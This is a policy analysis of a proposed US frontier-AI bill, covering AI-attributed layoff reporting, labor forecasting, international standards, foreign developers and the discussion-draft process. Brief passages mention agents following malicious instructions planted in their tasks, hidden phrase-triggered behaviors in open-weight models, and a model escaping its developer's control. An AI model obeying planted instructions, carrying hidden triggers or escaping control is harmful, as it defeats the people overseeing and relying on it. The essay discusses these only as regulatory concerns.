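Suppose an insurance company has 1,200 people at one site, each of whom processes 100 claims a week, for a total of 120,000. The company loses customers, and claims fall by 20% to 96,000. Around the same time, it adopts AI agents, which let each person process 120 claims a week. It now needs 96,000 ÷ 120 = 800 people, so it lays off 400.

Those 400 layoffs are just over 33% of the site's workforce, so the company must give notice. If the site had 1,300 people, the same layoffs would fall below both thresholds.

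The company has at least four reasonable ways to estimate AI's share:

| Method | Layoffs due to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fall in demand first (240 jobs), then AI | 160 | 40% |
| Count AI first, then the fall in demand (200 jobs) | 200 | 50% |
| Ask how many people it would have laid off without AI | 300 | 75% |
| Ask how many people it would have laid off if demand had held up | 0 | 0% |

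The first two methods are only arithmetic. The third assumes that without AI, managers would have laid off 100 people and kept the other surplus staff until customers returned. The fourth assumes that if demand had not fallen, the company would have laid off nobody and shrunk by not replacing people who quit. Both assumptions can be true, because 300 of the layoffs would not have happened without both AI and the fall in demand.

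The two causes may be linked. Goldman Sachs warned in October that businesses facing weaker demand may speed up automation to reduce labor costs, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). If the insurer bought the AI agents because it was losing customers, no formula can cleanly divide the layoffs between the two causes.

The employer can therefore choose the answer that suits it. A company might report 75% to impress investors with its use of AI, or it might decide that AI wasn't a substantial factor and report nothing because it fears angry customers or a union campaign. Under Section 251, any good-faith statement is enough, so a worker would have to show that the company didn't believe its figure. If a court then treated the whole notice as invalid, the company could owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, or about $4 million for 400 people earning $60,000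 a year.

The Labor Department could reduce the problem by telling every employer to use the third method, since the question is what AI changed. It could also ask for a range, such as 50% to 75%, and for facts that are easier to check, such as how many claims each person processed before and after.

### Results from the states

New York tried a simpler version in March 2025, when it added a checkbox to its layoff notices asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The article points out that the legislature never amended the statute to match the form, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether the question covers any contributing cause or only a sole cause.

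Underreporting is the more likely explanation for at least some of this. In a survey of employers in 13 countries that the OECD published on December 1, 9% of AI-using companies that had cut staff said AI played a major part, and another 24% called it a minor factor, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). If only half of New York's 160 companies used AI and they resembled those in the survey, about 26 should have ticked the box.

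Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers that issue mass layoff notices to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Unlike the federal draft, it doesn't require employers to give a percentage. The law took effect in October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

Employers' main objection is that they can't reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Maurer (2025), in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, an article for human resources managers, predicted that identifying such layoffs would be difficult. The insurance example supports the objection to the percentage, but the objection is much weaker for the rest of the notice because a company knows what software it installed and what training it offered. A drafter could keep the other parts and make the percentage optional until the Labor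 Department has a tested method.

### How many jobs AI has cost

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and discharges in a typical month. Some of the announced layoffs may never happen, and the count leaves out jobs that companies eliminate by freezing hiring or not replacing people who leave.

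The monthly figures vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The swings more likely come from a few large announcements and changes in how companies explain their cuts.

The OECD survey found that 11% of companies using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of companies not using it. This suggests AI hasn't caused widespread layoffs so far, although companies that adopt AI may have already been growing faster.

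Slower hiring seems to matter more than layoffs. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate panel in July that the data on young workers in exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing monthly job growth by about 25,000 by replacing human tasks and adding about 9,000 by helping other workers, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Announced AI layoffs averaged about 13,000 a month in the first 11 months of the year, around half of the estimated 25,000.

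Layoff notices don't show jobs that companies never advertised. They also miss most ordinary layoffs, because the layoff or the employer is too small to require notice. The Fair Warning Act, a bill from House Democrats, would cover employers with at least 50 workers and layoffs of at least 10 people at a site, and would count remote workers. It would expand coverage more than anything in section 251, but it still wouldn't measure hiring.

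### Measuring the effects

The June draft's data program is better suited to tracking slow hiring. Much of it matches the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025.

A research hub in the Labor Department would study how AI affects workers and plan for several possible levels of disruption. The department could hire up to 20 AI experts, initially for up to two years each. Within a year, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add or improve questions about AI in five existing surveys. One is the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, which would let researchers compare people's use of AI with what later happens to their jobs. But the draft authorizes no new money for the hub or the survey questions.

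AI developers and employers could also share anonymized data on how people use AI at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulation or antitrust cases. Developers can see which tasks customers give their models, something no household survey can measure well. Participation is voluntary, which is a weakness because a company about to replace half its staff has little reason to take part. Under the draft, officials must correct for this bias, but they would know little about the companies that stayed out.

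Congress could require the few large frontier developers to report total use of their AI by occupation. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a separate voluntary bill, so the developers may not resist much.

### Forecasting jobs and scoring the forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics already projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. The June draft would add forecasts two, four and eight years ahead for at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. Each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, meaning the forecaster should think there is a 60% chance that employment will fall inside the range, and a 20% chance each that it will fall below or above it.

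The department would later publish a score for each forecast using a "proper scoring rule", which is a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The draft doesn't choose one, but a standard rule for this kind of range is:

penalty = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose an occupation has 1 million jobs today. The department forecasts 850,000 to 950,000 in two years. A simple benchmark, which extends the past trend, gives 960,000 to 1,000,000. The table shows the penalties for two possible results, where lower is better.

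| Forecast | 900,000 jobs | 980,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Trend benchmark | 340,000 | 40,000 |

The penalty for width stops forecasters from giving a range so wide that it can't be wrong. The number 5 makes honesty the best strategy. Lowering the bottom of the range by one job always adds one penalty point, and avoids five if the result is lower still. This improves the expected score only while the chance of a result below the range is more than one in five, which puts the bottom at the 20th percentile.

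Over many forecasts, about 60% of results should fall inside their ranges, or nine out of 15 occupations. But one unexpected advance in AI could push all 15 below their ranges at once, so a single bad year wouldn't prove that the forecasters were careless.

The scoring is one of the best ideas in the title, but three details weaken it. First, the forecaster chooses the benchmark and could choose one that is easy to beat. The Secretary of Labor should choose it instead.

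Second, the forecasts must ignore future recessions, and the Secretary must try to adjust the scores if one occurs. Officials would then have to separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand, which is the same problem as with the 400 layoffs. The adjustment would also give them an excuse for a bad forecast. Publishing the unadjusted score next to the adjusted one would help.

Third, the duty to publish scores ends ten years after enactment. If the department used all the time allowed, it would publish its first forecasts after about 14 months and three more rounds before the program ended. The second round's eight-year forecasts would cover a period ending more than ten years after enactment, so the department would have to publish scores for at most one of the four rounds of eight-year forecasts.

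### Education grants and adjustment assistance

The education grants would go mainly through the National Science Foundation. They include scholarships for students in AI programs, research on teaching AI in schools, and up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community colleges and career schools. The grants could be useful, but the scholarships require a commitment to a career in advancing AI, so they wouldn't suit most laid-off claims processors.

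The draft proposes a $1 million study of a possible Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program for displaced workers. The June summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a 12-month deadline, but the House text allows two years. The study would draw on trade adjustment assistance, which gave retraining and extra income support to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. That program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

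Trade Adjustment Assistance had mixed results. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet, in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), found that participants earned less than similar displaced workers four years later. Many participants had finished their training during a severe recession, and people who choose long retraining may differ from those who take the first available job.

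Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) addressed that second problem by using the fact that some officials who decided cases were more lenient than others, and workers had little control over who got their case. Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their yearly advantage had faded by the end. So retraining can help, but a drafter shouldn't expect it to restore a career permanently.

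Officials in the trade program also had to decide what caused each job loss. The test in the statute was whether imports "contributed importantly", meaning that they were an important cause but not necessarily the largest. Congress could define "substantial factor" in layoff notices the same way. Investigators in trade cases could ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to imports, but for AI, most of the evidence is inside the company that ordered the layoffs.

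### Studying workers or protecting them

Unions can fairly object that Title II does more to study workers than to protect them. Its data, forecasting and adjustment sections authorize $53.5 million through 2030, but none of that money would pay or retrain displaced workers. Workers would also get no more notice than they do now.

Union leaders do want data. When SB 951 was introduced, Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labor federation, called for figures on AI layoffs and hiring freezes, according to Inland Empire Community News' *Senator Reyes Unveils SB 951 Requiring 90-Day Notice to Workers*. But the bill's original version also offered workers 90 days' notice and a right to bid for other jobs at the company. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh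 Job Displacement Risks*.

The best defense of studying first is that unemployment was only 4% in November and nobody knows which workers will need help. A program designed for call center workers might be useless to software engineers. But if the draft became law in July 2027, the study might not appear until July 2029, and Congress would then have to pass another bill. Workers who lost their jobs in the meantime would get nothing from the draft law.

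Later bills, such as the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, go further. Introduced in October by Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, it would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, so he will probably chair it when his party takes over the Senate in January.

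An advantage of Wyden's approach is that laid-off workers wouldn't have to prove that AI was responsible, as they might under the New Jersey bill. Its weakness is the 8.5% unemployment trigger for the longest benefits. Employment in American call centers is already 39% below its trend, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by Infobae, while national unemployment is less than half the trigger. Congress could add a second trigger for steep job losses in a single occupation, and the new labor data would help officials decide when to use it.

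The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would instead improve the reporting. Sen. Mark Warner and Sen. Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in the summer of 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. That would provide the national total that section 251 lacks, but employers would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI.

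## International cooperation and foreign developers

The June draft's only section on working with other governments is section 411, which the July bill dropped. Under that section, the Secretary of Energy and the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead and coordinate American work on international technical standards for AI and try to form coalitions with like-minded governments.

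A technical standard is an agreed way to do or measure something. For example, a coalition might agree on how to run the biology test in the lab's safety plan, including how many novices take part and what counts as a correct plan. A 40% success rate would then mean the same thing in Tokyo as in California, though the standard wouldn't settle whether 40% is too high.

The coalitions would also encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States, share research and data, and identify good ways to secure models. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors' op-ed in Bloomberg Government, argues that other countries are shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States shouldn't let them take the lead.

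### Who could join

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, federal officials would write detailed membership criteria. A member government would need:

- a high level of scientific and technological advancement
- sufficient intellectual property protection, safety standards and risk management
- research security measures and export controls

The criteria must also support the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, of which the draft mentions transparency, openness and decisions by consensus. A standards body that follows these principles publishes its drafts for comment, lets all its member countries take part, and tries to resolve objections instead of outvoting the objectors.

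These principles don't fit perfectly with the rest of the section. One asks standards bodies to help developing countries participate, but the first membership requirement would keep most of those countries out of the coalitions. The draft does allow separate work with emerging economies, and its sponsors could use that permission to invite those countries to comment on the coalitions' proposals.

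Section 411 has no deadline or funding, and the only report it requires concerns China, so officials could comply by holding a few meetings. A yearly report to Congress on which standards the coalitions proposed and which ones international bodies adopted would cost little and make inaction easier to notice.

Most of the wording comes from section 111 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced in February with Sens. Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. The section could still return. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that Congress could recombine the pieces of the June draft into one bill for a floor vote in December.

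### Standards are not safety rules

Section 411 doesn't provide for a treaty or mutual recognition of safety rules. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's checks. For example, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration can rely on European inspections of drug factories instead of sending its own inspectors. A similar agreement on AI might let an American verifier's assessment count in Europe. A treaty could go further and commit governments to restrict dangerous training or allow foreign inspectors into data centers.

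Starting with standards makes sense because governments can't rely on each other's test results until the tests are comparable. But even if a coalition agreed on excellent tests, one member could still let companies release models that failed them.

Standards could still affect American companies through the July bill, which requires large developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate widely accepted "national, international, and industry" practices. If a coalition produced a good biology test and labs widely adopted it, companies would have to explain how they use it, even without another law.

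### The exclusion of China

China couldn't join a coalition unless the U.S. Trade Representative found that it was meeting the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The Trade Representative already reports on this every year and has repeatedly described China's record as poor. The exclusion is therefore close to permanent, and ending it would depend on issues like industrial subsidies, which have little to do with AI safety.

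The June draft would also require federal officials to report on whether a coalition with China was in the interest of national security, how much technology might leak through it, and how they would address human rights. The Senate version instead requires them to explain "why" cooperation is in the national interest, which presumes that it is. The June draft's "whether" is better, but neither text specifies what happens if the answer is no. Under a literal reading, China would become eligible once the Trade Representative made the trade finding, so the sponsors should also require a favorable security finding.

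There is a strong case for excluding China from most of what the coalitions would do. Members would share research and methods for protecting models, and this information could help a competitor steal or copy those models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models and reproduce their abilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. China could also block proposals it disliked if a coalition worked by consensus.

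The case for including China is strongest on catastrophic risk. If a Chinese model helped someone make a pathogen, the disease could reach Americans regardless of relations between the two governments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because both wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and neither had to trust the other with weapon designs. China and the United States have a similar interest in warning each other about stolen model weights or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

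The exclusion covers only the coalitions under section 411, so the State Department could still negotiate with China elsewhere. The section also protects the right of any "person" to participate in international standards bodies, where Chinese experts are active. But the legal definition it borrows covers companies and individuals, not federal agencies. NIST staff could probably keep participating, since a standards body isn't one of the coalitions, but the drafters should add agencies to the clause.

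A good compromise would keep China out of the coalitions but expressly permit emergency warnings to China and talks with it on preventing catastrophes. Officials could tell China that a model had escaped and how to recognize its attacks without revealing how it was built.

### Whether the July bill reaches foreign developers

Unlike standards, the July bill might bind foreign companies. It covers only frontier developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase the June draft lacked.

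In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. A lab in Paris with customers in Chicago is clearly engaged in it. A lab that kept its model entirely inside China probably isn't, although the model could still escape or help someone build a weapon.

Courts also presume that federal laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In a 2010 securities case, the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce wasn't clear enough. A foreign lab could therefore accept that the bill covers its sales to Americans but argue that it doesn't cover how the lab trains models or guards their weights at home. The EU's AI Act avoids most of this uncertainty by covering any provider that puts models on the European market, wherever the provider is based. The sponsors could add a similar sentence to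 the bill for the American market.

The three examples below assume that the model in question took more than 10^26 operations to train.

| Example | Would the July bill apply? | Could the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab posts open weights that Americans download | Probably | Hardly, if the lab has no American assets |
| An American company hosts that model for customers | Not as a developer | Easily, if the company had any duties |
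| A European lab sells Americans access to its model | Yes | Usually |

A Chinese lab that posts a model's weights on a site Americans use is probably deploying the model, because the bill's definition covers making a model available for copying. The lab might argue that giving a model away isn't commerce, but it would have trouble making that argument if it also sold access to the model or used the free version to attract paying customers.

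The lab would then have to publish a model report and report critical safety incidents. It might escape the heavier duties because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts only AI spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose the lab spends $4 billion over three years, with $3.5 billion going to Chinese engineers, data centers and power companies and $0.5 billion to American suppliers. If only the $0.5 billion counts, the lab is below the $1 billion threshold and needs no safety plan or audit, while an American lab with the same budget would need both. Congress could fix this by counting worldwide spending by any developer that offers its model in the United States.

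Enforcement would be harder still. The Attorney General could sue a Chinese lab and perhaps win a penalty of $1 million a day, but a Chinese court wouldn't enforce it. The lab could ignore the judgment unless it had money, customers or staff in the United States. U.S. officials also couldn't tell whether the lab had reported every incident.

An American company that hosts a foreign lab's model, but has trained none itself, isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to file a report. This exemption makes enforcement harder, because the government can easily fine the host but has little power over the lab.

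An emergency order might not stop the host either. It binds outsiders only if they knowingly act "in concert or participation" with the developer. A host that pays the developer a share of its revenue would probably be bound, but one that downloaded the weights under an open license and has never spoken to the developer could argue that it is acting alone. The bill should let the Secretary order any company that offers the model in the United States to stop.

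Congress could also require hosts to check that a frontier model's developer has published the required report before they offer the model to Americans. If the developer hasn't, the host could test the model and publish a report itself, or choose another model. This would burden open models more than closed ones, but only those above the compute threshold. A company that can run such a large model for customers can probably afford some tests.

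The European lab has American customers and probably an American bank account or office, so a court could order it to pay. It also wants to keep selling in the United States, which is likely to matter more than any single fine. It might still avoid the upper tiers if it does most of its spending in Europe.

Under the July bill, only Commerce can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule could protect foreign labs, because they could also sue under it. If the President used sanctions law to cut off a dangerous Chinese model, its developer could claim in a Washington court that he should have waited for an order from Commerce. The sponsors could limit the right to sue to developers that have filed the reports the bill requires.

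### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese open models are already common in American business. House committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar released a report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. Airbnb told them it uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models.

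The main attraction of Chinese models is price. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. He also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run open models on their own computers, as the chairs point out, but it also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it isn't a good estimate of the whole market.

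Compliance costs are far too small to explain the gap. If the July bill cost a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue $50 million a year, the lab could recover the money by raising prices 0.5%. There is therefore little reason to fear that safety rules will drive large labs' customers to Chinese models, at least while the rules require mostly reports and audits.

The chairs want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from being spent on these models. CDO Magazine noted that private use was still legal in July. Most of it would remain legal under the chairs' plan. Rules for buyers are much easier to enforce than rules for Chinese labs because the buyers are in the United States.

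The evidence of danger is less developed. Uren calls the report's security case "a bit handwavy" because it warns of risks that ordinary tests might miss, a warning that applies to any AI model. DoorDash told the chairs that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. CAISI produced more specific evidence in 2025, when it tested DeepSeek's models and found that agents using the most secure one were about 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That supports keeping such agents away from a power plant's controls, but not necessarily from low-risk work such as handling restaurant reviews.

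The July bill might not cover even Kimi K2.5, the best-known model in the report. Moonshot's published figures suggest the model took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations to train before reinforcement learning, about 6% of the bill's threshold. Newer Chinese models may be larger, but a law about training frontier models can't replace rules on what agencies and utilities buy.

One advantage of open weights is that the government can test the model without the lab's permission. The June draft would have had CAISI evaluate foreign competitors' systems and look for security flaws that could come from adopting them. But as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains, an open-weight model doesn't necessarily come with its code or training data. Testers may therefore miss a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase triggers. Congress could keep the testing duty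 and have CAISI publish results for the foreign models that Americans use most, which would help companies that can't run their own tests.

### Using one document in Washington and Brussels

American developers that sell in Europe already have duties under the EU's AI Act. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, mainly models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

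These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. The table compares both with the July bill.

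| Document | July bill | EU | Could one document serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published | Sent to the Commission; companies publish a summary if needed to reduce risk | Mostly, if it covers both lists of risks |
| Model report | Published by the time of deployment | Sent to the Commission by the time of release | Yes, with a redacted public version |
| Report of stolen weights | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days under the code | Yes, if the company meets the 72-hour deadline |
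| Compliance audit | Yearly | No direct equivalent, though the code often requires outside evaluators | No, but the auditor could reuse some evidence |
| Summary of training data | Not required | Published | No |

A shared safety plan would need some additions for Europe. The code covers harmful manipulation, for example, which isn't on the July bill's list of catastrophic risks. A company would also sometimes have to report incidents sooner to meet the European deadline. The code allows only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a report filed after 70 hours would miss that deadline even though it met the federal one.

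A company can write one document for both governments without anyone's permission, as long as it meets the stricter requirement on each point. But the July bill has no provision for accepting a European filing that leaves out something the American rules require, even if it handles the same risk in another way. Congress could let the Under Secretary accept such filings when they protect Americans at least as well. American financial regulators already do this for some foreign banks that trade derivatives. This change wouldn't require a treaty or any promise from Europe, and the Under Secretary could stop accepting the filings if the European rules became weaker.

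## Releasing a discussion draft and using the responses

Outsiders found many of the drafting errors in the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, including the clause in the June draft that could have lowered the maximum penalty for some frauds committed with AI. They were able to do so because the sponsors published a discussion draft seven weeks before they introduced a bill.

A discussion draft has no bill number and goes to no committee, so its sponsors can rewrite or drop any part without a vote. Changing a bill after introduction is more awkward because cosponsors have signed on to a particular text, and the sponsors need either a committee amendment or a new bill.

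The sponsors also get this review for free. If 50 organizations each had a lawyer spend 40 hours on the June draft at $500 an hour, the work was worth $1 million.

Publishing a draft early lets sponsors learn who will oppose their proposal while they can still respond. It also lets other members support the proposal without promising to vote for it. Four members did so in June, and all later cosponsored the July bill. One of them, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the draft an encouraging first step and said he wanted to hear "how the people affected feel about it", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

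The main drawback of releasing a discussion draft is that opponents can attack it before it is finished, so a sponsor can suffer politically for a clause that she later removes. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no", although nobody had yet asked Congress to pass the draft. In Trahan's home state, a coalition that included Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center urged her to reconsider the limits on state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

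Access is also unequal, because well-connected groups can comment before publication. IAPP wrote that Washington's AI policy community had been engaging with the expected framework for many weeks. It also repeated a rumor that Obernolte and the White House had discussed the framework's priorities. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, apparently had the story before the official announcement, which it added later to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, according to a note on the article. A community college or a small software company probably first saw the 269-page draft on June 4.

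### How it differs from an agency's comment period

When a federal agency takes comments on a proposed rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to consider them and explain the final rule, and courts require it to answer significant comments. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so the agency can't add something that nobody could have expected. Agencies usually post the comments online.

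Members of Congress have none of these duties. Obernolte and Trahan could have declined to accept comments, kept the ones they received secret, or introduced a bill that ignored them all. If a hospital association had warned them that the preemption clause would block a useful state rule on medical AI, they could have ignored the warning, whereas an agency that did so could lose in court.

The July bill added a power to issue emergency orders. The June draft had no such power, so nobody could comment on the orders' 45-day limit or hearing rules before the bill was introduced. An agency that added a power this large to a final rule would probably have had to ask for comments again.

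There are good reasons to give legislators more freedom than agencies. They have to make political bargains, and a member who owed every commenter a reasoned answer would have trouble trading a clause for a vote. Seven weeks is also much less time than most rulemakings take. But the sponsors could have posted the comments and explained the main changes without giving up any of that freedom.

If the July bill passed, commenters would get a second chance in its three required rulemakings. They could push for stricter minimum requirements for safety plans, but they couldn't get the preemption clause changed, because the Under Secretary can't rewrite the statute.

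### Two earlier drafts on privacy

Congress tried the same method twice on data privacy. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) would both have set national rules and displaced many state privacy laws.

| | ADPPA | APRA | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft published | June 3, 2022 | April 7, 2024 | June 4, 2026 |
| Bill introduced | 18 days later | 79 days later | 49 days later (frontier part only) |
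| Lead sponsors | Top Democrat and top Republican on the House committee, top Republican on the Senate committee | Chairs of both committees | Two members without committee leadership posts |
| Furthest stage | Approved by the full House committee, 53 to 2 | Approved by a House subcommittee | Referred to two House committees |

Consultation changed the ADPPA. The draft barred people from suing companies until four years after the law took effect, and the committee's version cut the wait to two. The committee also gave California's privacy agency power to enforce the federal law, but some California Democrats still objected. Two cast the only votes against the bill in committee, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said in September 2022 that it didn't guarantee the same protections as California's law. Sen. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement provisions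 too weak. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

Cantwell then cosponsored the APRA with Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House committee. They revised the draft in May and June 2024. The June revision removed civil rights protections and a requirement to assess the effects of algorithms, apparently to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups turned against the bill, and House Republican leaders still opposed it. On June 27 the committee canceled its markup minutes before it was due to start.

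The ADPPA's sponsors persuaded nearly everyone on their committee but not the two people who controlled the next steps. The APRA's sponsors made a concession that lost them allies without gaining enough new ones. Obernolte and Trahan could face both problems because neither leads the committee handling their bill, and almost any change to the preemption clause will please one side and anger the other.

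### The responses to the June draft

The sponsors' op-ed in Bloomberg Government invited responses from workers, researchers, startups, frontier labs, educators, civil society, state leaders and the public. In an interview with Hendrix, Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer". But neither the op-ed nor Obernolte's announcement gave a deadline or an address for comments, and MeriTalk reported that the sponsors had no timeline for introducing a bill. The bill came out in July, so an organization that had planned to send a careful response in September would have been too late to influence it.

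Some responses came within hours. On June 4, the three Democrats who chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and couldn't serve as the basis for productive dialogue. One of them, Rep. Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, so his criticism was a bad sign for the sponsors' hopes of Democratic support.

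AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told reporters that the labor federation would applaud any serious effort to regulate dangerous AI, but opposed preempting state authority over the "development and implementation of AI". Her position seems to rule out almost any preemption clause. An earlier letter on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to unions, was more helpful to a drafter because it made a request the sponsors could write into a bill. In it, the AFL-CIO, the AFT, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for federal legislation that was "a floor, not a ceiling".

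State lawmakers wanted the preemption clause removed. Their June letter had signatures from 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios, so the sponsors couldn't treat it as a complaint from one party. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called limiting the states "a generational mistake".

The technology industry was divided. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two large trade groups, supported the draft. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) praised its transparency rules, independent audits and single federal standard in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, but wanted the sponsors to fix the details. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry groups among the opponents, along with civil society and labor.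 A company that likes preemption may still object to paying for a licensed verifier. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Bullock's public response may have been the most useful. He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed its preemption clause. He also wanted them to protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and to require companies to act on what auditors find. Trahan's office signaled that it might be willing to make the last two changes.

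Bullock also responded to the Democratic commission, asking which bill did meet the moment if this draft didn't. Most of the alternatives then in Congress were much less ambitious. That is a fair reply to the claim that the draft was too weak, but it doesn't answer the unions, who could prefer no federal law to one that blocked stronger state laws.

### What changed

| Subject | June draft | July bill | November outline |
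|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier AI, jobs, fraud, cybersecurity and research | Frontier AI only | Adds duties on self-improving AI |
| Company tiers | Two, based on revenue | Three, with the upper two based on revenue and AI spending | No change reported |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Wider reporting; no new deadline reported |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones | Adds audits of self-improvement |
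| Emergency orders | None | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | No change reported |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties in three subjects, with no end date | Blocks only weaker state laws |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No section | No change reported |

The best evidence that comments mattered comes from the bill's sponsors. In *What They're Saying*, released in late July, Lori Trahan's office credited seven weeks of feedback with narrowing the preemption clause and sharpening the rules on audits and reporting. The claim is plausible, but the release was promoting the bill and doesn't identify which comments led to which changes. The office also chose whom to quote, though several of those people had criticized the June draft and still wanted changes to the July bill.

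The narrower preemption clause has the clearest link to public comments. The July clause lists three subjects, which brings it closer to the one-to-one preemption Bullock had proposed. The sponsors rejected the state lawmakers' request to remove preemption entirely. It is impossible to tell whether Bullock's detailed argument or the volume of opposition had more effect, and the sponsors may have needed both.

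No prominent public comment seems to have asked the sponsors to remove the three-year limit on preemption. In June, Trahan defended the limit as a "forcing function" that would make Congress return to the subject. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post, which in her view Congress never had to evaluate seriously. Seven weeks later the sponsors had removed the limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized them for permanently restricting what states can do. Perhaps Obernolte or the industry wanted preemption to be permanent in exchange for making it narrower. A private request would leave no public record, so this is only a guess.

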